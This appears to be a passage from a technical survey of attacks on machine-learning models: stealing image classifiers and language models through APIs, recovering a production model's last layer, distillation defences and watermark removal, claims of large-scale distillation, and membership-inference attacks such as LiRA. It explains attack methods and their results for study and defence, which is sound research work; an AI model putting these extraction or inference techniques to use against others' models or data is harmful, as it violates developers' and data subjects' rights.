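| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| Generated | 78.8% | 77.3% | 74.0% |

With real pictures, the most accurate target was the easiest to copy, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Oliynyk and colleagues explain this by separating the target's correct answers from its mistakes. If A is the target's accuracy, c is the share of its correct answers that the surrogate repeats, and w is the share of its mistakes that the surrogate repeats, then

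agreement = A × c + (1 − A) × w

A surrogate with the same architecture as the pre-trained ResNet-34 matched 98.2% of the target's correct predictions (c) and 51.4% of its wrong ones (w). Since the target's accuracy was 97.1%, the overall agreement was 0.971 × 0.982 + 0.029 × 0.514, or about 96.8%. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, w was only 21.1%. Mistakes are hard to copy because they follow no rule that the surrogate can learn from other examples, and an accurate target makes fewer of them.

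A copy rarely agrees with its target more often than the target is correct, but it can, because it can also repeat some of the target's mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the target's accuracy as a limit on agreement, but one of their copies agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of the test pictures, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%.

The row for generated pictures suggests how both studies can be right. With this weaker attack, the most accurate target was the hardest to copy, as in SecurityNet. Whether a more accurate target is easier or harder to copy appears to depend on the thief's pictures and surrogate. A thief with suitable pictures and a good surrogate can learn nearly all of the target's correct answers, so the thief benefits when the target has more of them. A thief with poor pictures or a poorly trained surrogate learns only part of the target's behaviour, and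 an accurate target may be more complicated to learn.

Three targets are too few to establish this, and the most accurate one was also the only one with pre-training. Oliynyk and colleagues found that pre-training had its own effect. They used a SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch. When it learned from CIFAR-10 pictures, its agreement was 90.3% with the pre-trained target and 91.4% with the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch. When it learned from generated pictures, the figures were 51.0% and 68.3%. A surrogate apparently copies a target better when both started training in the same way.

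Their results also show how much a thief can gain from having the original training pictures. A ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet reached 96.3% accuracy, more than four percentage points above the target. This is probably because a classifier gets nearly all of its own training pictures right, so its answers to them are close to the true labels. The thief is in effect training an ordinary classifier with a better architecture and pre-trained weights, so the copy's accuracy is a poor measure of how much the target leaked.

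CINIC-10 is a more realistic source, since a thief who knows what an API does can collect similar pictures from the web. Only 18% of the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed tested this kind of data. With 45,000 CINIC-10 pictures, the ResNet-18 copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch had 89.4% accuracy, compared with 95.3% with CIFAR-10 pictures and 77.1% with generated ones. Atli and colleagues add that an operator cannot easily detect a thief who has suitable pictures, because the queries look like an ordinary customer's.

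In the studies that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, attackers who lacked real pictures often sent millions of generated ones. Oliynyk and colleagues instead used active learning, which selects the pictures likely to improve the surrogate most, and reached 78.5% accuracy with 10,000 queries. One earlier label-only attack needed 20 million queries to reach 78.7%. Two others reached 84.5% and 87.9% with 8 million queries each. The query count was low partly because the image generator and the pre-trained surrogate had both learned from real pictures that other people had collected.

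A thief may also misjudge the surrogate's accuracy. The surrogate trained on generated pictures scored about 95% on other generated pictures that the thief had set aside for testing, but 77.1% on real ones. With CINIC-10, the thief would have underestimated the accuracy, measuring 71.0% for a surrogate that scored 89.4% on the CIFAR-10 test set.

So many factors affect an attack that its success rate means little unless the researchers state what the attacker had. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a set of guidelines for research on model stealing, recommends specifying the attacker's pictures, the outputs the attacker sees and what the attacker knows about the target's architecture. It also recommends attacking the same target as earlier work, or training a new one to about the same performance. Matching earlier targets makes comparisons between attacks fairer, but it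 can keep a weak target in use for years. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses targets that its researchers trained themselves, one for each dataset.

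## Copying a language model through an API

An attacker can copy a language model by recovering some of its parameters or by training a surrogate to imitate it. Researchers have recovered only one layer from each of a few commercial models. Imitation is cheap enough to do on a very large scale, and developers have accused their competitors of doing so.

### Recovering one layer of the weights

The best-known recovery of parameters comes from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. It exploits the last step a language model takes before it produces probabilities. The earlier layers turn a prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

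scores = W × g

A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has dimensions. For example, LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096.

Here is an invented model with five tokens and a hidden size of two:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, g = (3, 1) | Prompt B, g = (1, 2) | Prompt C, g = (5, 0) |
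|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| fox | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| hen | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| owl | 1, −1 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can work out that column C is twice column A minus column B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because every list of two numbers is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). Each column contains five scores, but the columns span only two dimensions, so the hidden size is two.

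Nobody could spot such mixtures by eye among thousands of columns, so the researchers used singular values. A standard calculation finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the columns spread along it. For the three columns above, the singular values are 15.1, 4.0 and 0. Two are above zero, so the hidden size is two. In a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into tiny numbers, so the researchers look for where the values suddenly drop. With Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model whose hidden size is 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with each new prompt until it reached 2,048 and then stopped.

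Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six open-weight models. The estimate of the hidden size was off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, which they traced to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation recovers W, but only up to an unknown h-by-h matrix. In the example, suppose the model's developer doubled the first column of W and halved the first number in every hidden vector. The row for "cat" would become (2, 0) and the hidden vector for prompt A would become (1.5, 1), so the score would still be 3. Infinitely many pairs of W and g produce the same scores, so the scores don't reveal which pair the model uses.

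Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores, so the researchers first had to reconstruct it from the limited outputs callers could see. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed the hidden sizes they found.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
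| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper states in one place that the team fully recovered W for all five models, but according to a note on its results, they did not attempt this on the last three, to protect the weights. After the researchers used the real matrix to correct for the unknown factor, the recovered weights for ada and babbage differed from the real ones by less than 0.001 on average.

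The attacker recovers very little of the model this way. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer's weight matrix, W, would contain 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the weights. A language model can't run on its last layer alone. The other layers contain non-linear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them, nor any immediate practical consequences of learning W. The hidden size is more useful to a competitor because it gives a rough idea of the model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret. The method depended on particular API settings, which OpenAI and Google restricted after the researchers reported the problem.

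### Six ways to imitate a model

An attacker who wants a working copy of a language model has to train another model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. In the preprint *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six published methods under the same conditions, using a benchmark they call MEA-Bench. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model also from Meta. Each attack could send 1,000 queries and received only text in return.

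Three of the attacks train the surrogate directly on the target's answers:

- SeqKD sends questions from a fixed pool and trains on the complete answers.
- Model Leeching puts the questions into templates and keeps only the short answer that it extracts from each reply.
- QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the rest from templates and from the target's earlier answers.

The other three also use the surrogate's own answers. LoRD repeatedly compares them with the target's answers, and SODA trains an existing SeqKD surrogate to prefer the target's answer to its own. GAD trains a second network to tell the two models' answers apart and trains the surrogate to fool that network.

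The researchers measured accuracy on six standard tests, weighting each equally. The table includes two of them, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The researchers measured fidelity on 3,000 open-ended prompts with BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the wording and meaning of two texts. On their scale, identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. They also recorded repetition, the share of four-token sequences in a reply that had already appeared earlier in the same reply.

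| Attack | Average accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 58.64% | 84.84% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 63.35% | 77.48% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| SODA | 61.12% | 58.47% | 85.06% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 58.52% | 84.08% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 46.40% | 84.46% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 35.10% | 86.05% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

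The ranking depends on the measure because the measures test different things. Model Leeching discards everything but the short answer, so its surrogate can pass tests without learning to write like the target. GAD's surrogate was the best at school mathematics and the worst at MMLU. More than half of the four-token sequences in its open-ended replies were repeats, but this repetition barely lowers its accuracy scores because, for five of the six accuracy tests, the researchers compared the probabilities that the surrogate gave to the listed options without having it write anything.

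The top three attacks are within 0.07 percentage points of one another, too close to rank. Repeated runs may vary by much more. In a later experiment with the same two models and the same number of queries, SeqKD reached only 58.29%, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### How much the surrogates learned

A surrogate's final score doesn't show how much it learned from the target. For that, a reader needs the share of the original gap that the attack closed:

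share closed = (surrogate after − surrogate before) / (target − surrogate before)

MEA-Bench includes neither the target's accuracy nor the surrogate's accuracy before the attack, so readers can't calculate from its results how much of the gap between the two models the attack closed. Suppose the target scores 80% and the surrogate scores 61% after the attack. The attack closed just over half of the gap if the surrogate started at 40%, but only 5% of it if the surrogate started at 60%.

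The appendix gives a strong hint that the surrogates learned little. The researchers repeated four of the attacks with 100 queries and with 10,000.

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 | Accuracy, 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 | Fidelity, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
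| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |

With 100 queries, all four surrogates had nearly the same accuracy and fidelity, although the attacks work in different ways. SeqKD made one pass through the answers and updated the weights once for every 32, so 100 answers produced at most four updates. The scores at 100 queries are therefore probably close to those of the untouched 8B model, which had already learned to follow instructions and may have resembled the target because Meta trained both. If the scores are that close, the attacks added almost nothing to the model's accuracy, and Model Leeching made it less like the target.

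This also makes it less surprising that more queries often failed to help. General questions teach an already capable surrogate little, and badly chosen training data can make it worse. Model Leeching's fidelity fell because more training on clipped answers taught the surrogate to write clipped answers. The training settings are unlikely to be the cause, because QEDKS used the same learning rate and number of passes, trained on complete answers, and kept its fidelity.

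SeqKD and SODA lost fidelity for a different reason. With 10,000 queries, their surrogates' repetition rose from about 0.12 to 0.46 for SeqKD and 0.41 for SODA. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between attacks to how each gathers queries and trains its surrogate, but did not isolate the cause of the repetition. They used the same settings at every query budget and always kept the final version of the surrogate. A real thief would try several settings and keep the best result, so the decline at 10,000 queries does not show that a large set of answers is useless.

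The targets were also open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves. A surrogate may learn more from a commercial model, particularly about a specialised skill. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) copied the skill of grading other models' answers from targets that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports accuracies of up to 87.0% when the surrogate chose the better of two answers and 73.3% when it scored a single answer. The low budget was about 300 queries and the normal budget about 2,000. So few queries may have been enough because grading is only a small part of what a language model can do.

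### Defences with four different aims

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences with another pair of models, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate. This surrogate had not been trained to follow instructions, so the target's answers could improve it more. They ran SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA, each with 1,000 queries, against most of the defences.

Three of the defences alter the target's answers to make them worse training material. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) changes how the target chooses its words. DOGe retrains the target's output layer, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each finished answer. The table shows the surrogates' average accuracy.

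| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Only ADS against QEDKS made a difference of more than about one percentage point, and two of the nine surrogates were slightly more accurate with the defence than without it. MEA-Bench did not measure whether the altered answers were worse for honest customers, so even the one clear success may have given them worse answers.

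ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity aim to mark the copy instead of weakening it. They hide a statistical pattern in the target's word choices, in the hope that a surrogate trained on the target's output will reproduce it. The owner can then test a suspected copy for the pattern. None of the three worked reliably. ADFP's detector found no trace of its pattern in the SeqKD and SODA surrogates.

Radioactivity produced a more worrying result. Its detector reports a p-value, the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong by chance in a model that never learned it. The p-value was about 0.000000025 for the QEDKS surrogate trained on marked answers, and almost the same for one trained on unmarked answers. An owner who tested only the suspicious model would have mistaken a pattern unrelated to the mark for overwhelming evidence of it.

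Thieves can also try to remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training on them. In tests on SeqKD surrogates, again with the Llama models, translating the answers into French and back raised Radioactivity's p-value from 0.309 to 0.797, but 0.309 was already too high to be evidence of a mark. The translation also reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 58.05% to 48.62%. Paraphrasing the answers reduced accuracy by only two percentage points, but fidelity fell by more than half.

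Another group of defences tries to detect the attack while the queries are arriving. The detectors MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of QEDKS queries. Of the 20 batches of SeqKD queries, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one, probably because 80% of the fixed pool consists of prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, so the queries look like ordinary use. A third detector, PRADA, caught at most one attack batch in 20 and wrongly flagged one of the four ordinary batches. Four batches are too few to measure false alarms, because a detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

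MMD did far better in an earlier test by its designers, two of whom also worked on MEA-Bench. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reported that it caught 100% of pure attack traffic, with false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary traffic. MMD converts queries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and checks whether a group of them differs from normal traffic. The earlier test used groups of 1,500 queries, compared with 50 in MEA-Bench, and small differences are easier to detect in larger groups. The attackers' queries also came from more distinctive sources, such as medical questions and Wikipedia text. When only 5% of the queries in a group came from an attacker, MMD caught 59.0% of the groups.

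The fourth aim is to prove that a suspicious model descends from the target. DuFFin, the only defence of this type in MEA-Bench, measures how often the two models give the same answers to 508 multiple-choice questions. The three surrogates matched the target on 25.2% (SeqKD), 25.4% (SODA) and 46.7% (QEDKS) of the questions. Four models that had not been part of any attack matched it on between 27.8% and 70.5%. The AUC was 0.167, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so DuFFin would usually have identified the wrong model as the copy.

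One of those four comparison models was the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, from which all the surrogates started. DuFFin's results therefore include the before-and-after comparison that is missing elsewhere. Agreement with the target was 27.8% before copying. SeqKD and SODA lowered it slightly, and QEDKS raised it by almost 19 percentage points. On this measure, at least, 1,000 well-chosen queries transferred some of the target's behaviour, and DuFFin detected the copy better when more of that behaviour had transferred.

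Unlike these ten defences, *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) steers suspected attackers towards topics on which the answers are accurate but useless for the tasks they want to copy. With GPT-4.1 as the target, this reduced the surrogate's agreement with the target by 6.2% on average without making the answers less accurate for ordinary users. The method works best on attackers who base each question on the previous answer, as QEDKS does. Attackers with a fixed list of questions would be less likely to move to those topics.

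### Developers' claims of large-scale copying

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but they object when competitors distill those models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to distill its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). OpenAI made similar accusations to US lawmakers that month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026).

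Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). It named seven Chinese developers in a later threat report. There, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, according to *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (Infobae, 2026). The total attributed to Alibaba is about 15,000 times the largest query budget in MEA-Bench, so the weak results in that benchmark are little evidence of what a campaign of this size could achieve.

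The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training data a competitor obtained. Infobae reports that Anthropic claims Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and passed the answers off as its own model's. Anthropic also claims that Alibaba used Claude to help build Alibaba's internal training systems. Both would break Anthropic's rules, but neither involves training a model on Claude's answers.

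Outsiders cannot check the totals because the evidence is in Anthropic's own records. The company linked the accounts to particular developers through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* adds that other companies in the industry had told Anthropic they had seen similar behaviour. Their reports provide some corroboration, but their records are also private.

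The US government made its own accusations in September 2026, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. But one of the twelve is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and after R1, which the advisory itself dates to early 2025. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later update, but the passage does not mention one. The mistake doesn't show that the accusation is false, but it is a reason to want the underlying evidence.

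Some of the response from China disputes Anthropic's motives more than its figures. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven developers that Anthropic later accused. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment.

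Even if every count is right, how much the copiers gained is unknown. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, which also reported that the company could not precisely quantify them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

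Several of the accused companies publish open-weight models that outsiders can compare with Claude, but a resemblance would prove little. In the DuFFin test, the model that agreed most with the target was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which came from the same developer but was not involved in any of the attacks. Chinese developers may also collect Claude's writing from public web pages without using its API. Measuring how much the disputed data helped would require training one of the accused models again without it, which only its developer could do.

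## Finding out whether an example was in the training data

Membership inference works because training reduces a model's loss on the examples it learns from. A classifier is therefore usually more confident about a picture from its training set than about a similar new one. The difference can be slight, and confidence also depends on how easy the picture is to classify. Almost any classifier will be confident about a clear photograph of a cat, even one it was not trained on. A good attack has to separate this effect from the effect of training.

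### Three attacks on public classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks on the classifiers in SecurityNet. In the simplest, the attacker declares a picture a member if the classifier labels it correctly. The AUC of this correctness attack depends only on the overfitting level:

AUC = 0.5 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

If a classifier has 98% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, inferring membership from whether it classifies an example correctly gives an AUC of 0.54. When the attacker compares a random member with a random non-member, the classifier gets the member right and the non-member wrong in 9.8% of pairs. It gets both right or both wrong in another 88.4%, and each of those ties counts as half.

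The second attack uses the posteriors. Ordinary entropy measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability over the classes, so it is low for any confident answer, including a wrong one. Modified entropy also takes account of the correct class:

modified entropy = −(1 − p) ln p − Σ pₖ ln(1 − pₖ)

Here p is the probability of the correct class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. Suppose the posteriors are cat 0.91, dog 0.07 and fox 0.02. If the picture does show a cat, the modified entropy is

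−0.09 ln 0.91 − 0.07 ln 0.93 − 0.02 ln 0.98 = 0.0085 + 0.0051 + 0.0004 = 0.014

If the picture shows a dog, it is

−0.93 ln 0.07 − 0.91 ln 0.09 − 0.02 ln 0.98 = 2.47 + 2.19 + 0.0004 = 4.66

The ordinary entropy is 0.35 in both cases. The attacker treats a low modified entropy as a sign that the example was in the training data, because training pushes the classifier towards confident, correct answers.

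In the third attack, the attacker trains a small neural network to recognize members from their posteriors. Zhang and colleagues used layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The network learns from pictures whose membership the attacker already knows, so the attacker in these experiments has part of the target's training set.

### Results on the public classifiers

On the benchmark models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the modified-entropy attack had an average AUC of about 0.565, and the neural-network attack usually did no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reported much better results on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues think the earlier targets were easier because they were less accurate and more overfitted. An accurate classifier's mistakes reveal little about which examples it was trained on. With 95% test accuracy, the overfitting level can be at most 5 percentage points, so by the formula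 for the correctness attack, the AUC can be at most 0.525.

The bird classifiers trained on CUB-200-2011 were far more vulnerable. The modified-entropy attack had an AUC above 0.8 on almost all of them. On ImageNet-1k, the AUC was generally below 0.6, even though those classifiers overfit more than the ones for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ImageNet-1k's large and varied training set makes the attack harder. ImageNet-1k also has far more pictures per class than CUB-200-2011, where a single picture probably has much more influence on what the classifier learns about a species.

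Within a dataset, classifiers that overfit more were somewhat more vulnerable, but the correlation was weak (0.204 on CIFAR-10 and 0.247 on ImageNet-1k), so differences in overfitting account for only about 4% and 6% of the variation in AUC. The benchmark models for one dataset overfit to fairly similar degrees, which makes any correlation harder to detect. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark and security models together, the correlation was 0.609.

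The neural network did poorly on ImageNet-1k until Zhang and colleagues gave it only the three highest posteriors for each picture. This raised its AUC by 5.1% on average, close to the modified-entropy attack's. Previous research had found that the top three posteriors worked only as well as the full list. With 1,000 classes, the network's first layer needs 64,000 weights for the full list but only 192 for the top three, and the shorter input gives it far less irrelevant detail to learn from. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200-2011, which have fewer classes.

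The less accurate cluster of CIFAR-10 security models appeared less vulnerable than benchmark models with similar overfitting. Zhang and colleagues warn that researchers who test poorly trained models may therefore underestimate the risk. As with model stealing, though, training against adversarial inputs could also explain the difference. Researchers who train their own target models can also overestimate the risk, as happened in the earlier CIFAR-10 results, if those models overfit more than the ones developers release.

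All of these results are AUCs, so they do not show whether the attacker could identify a few pictures with near certainty.

### LiRA: how the target would behave with and without the example

In their 2021 paper on membership inference, Carlini and colleagues introduced a stronger attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, which corrects for the difficulty of each example. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the picture and some without it, and records the probability p that each gives to the correct class. The attacker then converts each probability to ln(p/(1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Fitting one curve to the models trained with the picture and another to the rest takes just four numbers, a mean and a variance for each. Finally, the attacker queries the target and calculates

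likelihood ratio = height of the "with" curve at the target's value / height of the "without" curve at the same value

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the picture was in the training data.

For each of two invented pictures, the target gives the correct class a probability of 0.97, which converts to a logit of 3.48. All the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Hard picture | Easy picture |
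|---|---|---|
| Mean of reference models trained with it | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Mean of reference models trained without it | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Target's value | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Likelihood ratio | 19 | 0.53 |

The simple loss attack would treat these pictures alike. LiRA uses the fact that models rarely become this confident about the hard picture without training on it, but are usually even more confident about the easy one.

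LiRA uses a ratio because of a result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For a fixed false-positive rate, no test finds more members than one that sets a threshold on the ratio of the two likelihoods. This guarantee applies to the exact probability of obtaining the whole target model, which nobody can calculate. LiRA uses the loss on one example instead and assumes normal distributions, so it only approximates the best test. Even so, Carlini and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 it found ten times as many members at low false-positive rates as previous attacks. A modest AUC from a simpler attack on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is safe.

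### Why LiRA is hard to run on a released model

The attacker needs reference models that resemble the target, with similar training data, the same kind of network and roughly the same training settings. Researchers who train their own targets have all of these. For a public model, they may have to guess the settings, and the developers have already chosen the training data, which was also a problem for Zhang and colleagues with SecurityNet.

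The amount of computation would have been another obstacle. The original LiRA experiments used up to 256 reference models. Training that many for each of SecurityNet's 220 architectures, on one dataset apiece, would take 56,320 training runs. Offline LiRA requires less computation because it needs only models trained without the example. It measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for such a model, but doesn't compare it with models trained on the example.

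*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* examines how much LiRA's success depends on favourable conditions. The researchers gave the attacker 256 reference models for each target and used three image datasets and one set of shopping records. But they trained the targets as a careful developer might, using several techniques against overfitting and, where possible, starting from a pre-trained network. The techniques against overfitting weakened the attack considerably, and pre-training weakened it further and made the models more accurate.

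They also made the attacker choose a threshold using the reference models. Many evaluations instead set it using the target's scores on known members and non-members, which a real attacker would not have. When the threshold came from the reference models, the false-positive rate often missed its intended value. The paper notes earlier evidence that even a mild mismatch between the reference models and the target can increase false positives.

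The share of members among the candidates also matters. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 15% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The next table shows the results when an attacker tests 1,000 members mixed with different numbers of non-members.

| Non-members tested | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 10 | 94% |
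| 9,000 | 150 | 90 | 63% |
| 99,000 | 150 | 990 | 13% |

Most published tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. Someone trying to find out which patients in a region were in a hospital's training set would face a proportion closer to the last row. In the re-test, LiRA's positive predictions often went from almost always right to much less reliable when members made up 10% or less of the candidates.

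The list of exposed examples also changed from one training run to the next. An earlier study cited in the paper compared repeated runs of six attacks, including LiRA, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the index was below 0.4 for all except the simple loss attack. At that level, two lists of 100 pictures each would share at most 57. In the re-test, rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable than lists made with a strict threshold, although the top of a single ranking still varied. A developer who protects only the examples flagged in one test may therefore miss others that are equally exposed.

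The researchers found that the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data was strongly related to LiRA's success, so it can serve as a warning sign that takes less computation. This ratio can be large even when the model's accuracy is similar on both sets of data. That may explain why the overfitting level, which depends only on accuracy, predicted so little of the variation among the classifiers in SecurityNet.

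### Language-model tests that measured the date

Attackers can use the same clue against a language model. They calculate its average loss over the tokens of a passage and guess that a passage with a low loss was in the training data. Checking the guess is difficult when the developer has not published that data. Some researchers have therefore counted texts from before the training data's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential benchmark of this kind, WikiMIA, which sorts Wikipedia articles by date.

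Attacks did well on such tests, with AUCs of about 0.8, but people can often tell old articles from new ones without using the model. An article that reports the result of a 2024 election cannot have been in the training data of a model from 2023. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites a study in which a classifier that only counted words, and never queried the language model, separated members from non-members almost perfectly. Das and colleagues (2024) called such methods blind baselines and argued that they beat published membership attacks. If a blind baseline does as well as an attack, the attack's score is not evidence that the model leaks anything.

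Duan and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by taking members from the training portion of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and non-members from its test portion. According to Al Sahili and colleagues, most existing attacks did little better than guessing in this setup. Critics objected that the design deliberately minimises the differences between the two groups. However, under the standard definition of membership inference, as given by Carlini and colleagues, both groups also come from the same source, because otherwise an attacker could succeed by recognising the source.

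The near-random results could mean that language models reveal little about individual training texts, or that the attacks were too weak to detect what the models reveal. Most of the attacks tested on large models saved compute by not training reference models, which make LiRA effective on images.

### LiRA on pre-trained language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each experiment, they took a fixed pool of web texts and trained every model on a random half. Each text was therefore in the training data of about half the models, and the texts used to train a model did not differ in date or subject from the rest of the pool.

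The first tests used models of 140 million parameters, each trained once on about 7 million texts. LiRA's AUC was 0.594 with four reference models and 0.678 with 64. Doubling the number from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%, and it never reached 0.7. A rival attack designed to need fewer reference models did better with four (0.643) but worse with 64 (0.658). LiRA did clearly better than guessing, which shows that pre-trained language models leak membership, but the levelling off suggests that more reference models would not have helped it much.

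Hayes and colleagues then attacked models of different sizes. They followed a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, and trained on each text once. The AUCs with 128 reference models were:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
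| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The larger models were not consistently safer or more exposed. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size, since they increased the amount of data in proportion to the model, and they have no firm explanation for the variation. When they kept the training set at about 8.3 million texts, the true-positive rate rose steadily with model size. A larger model apparently retains more about each text if the amount of data stays the same, but developers usually give larger models more data.

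Repetition had a clearer effect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its training data. When the researchers trained the same architecture for two passes on half as much data, the AUC rose to 0.744. A 140-million-parameter model's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. (The first value is lower than the 0.68 for the earlier model of that size, probably because of a different learning rate.) However, at the lowest false-positive rates, the attack identified fewer members after the later passes than after the earlier ones, which the AUC alone would not show.

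Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA's result for a single text could change with the random order of training or the choice of target model. For many members, they estimated that LiRA's chance of correctly recognizing the text was close to 50%. Longer texts and those that appeared late in training were easier to recognize.

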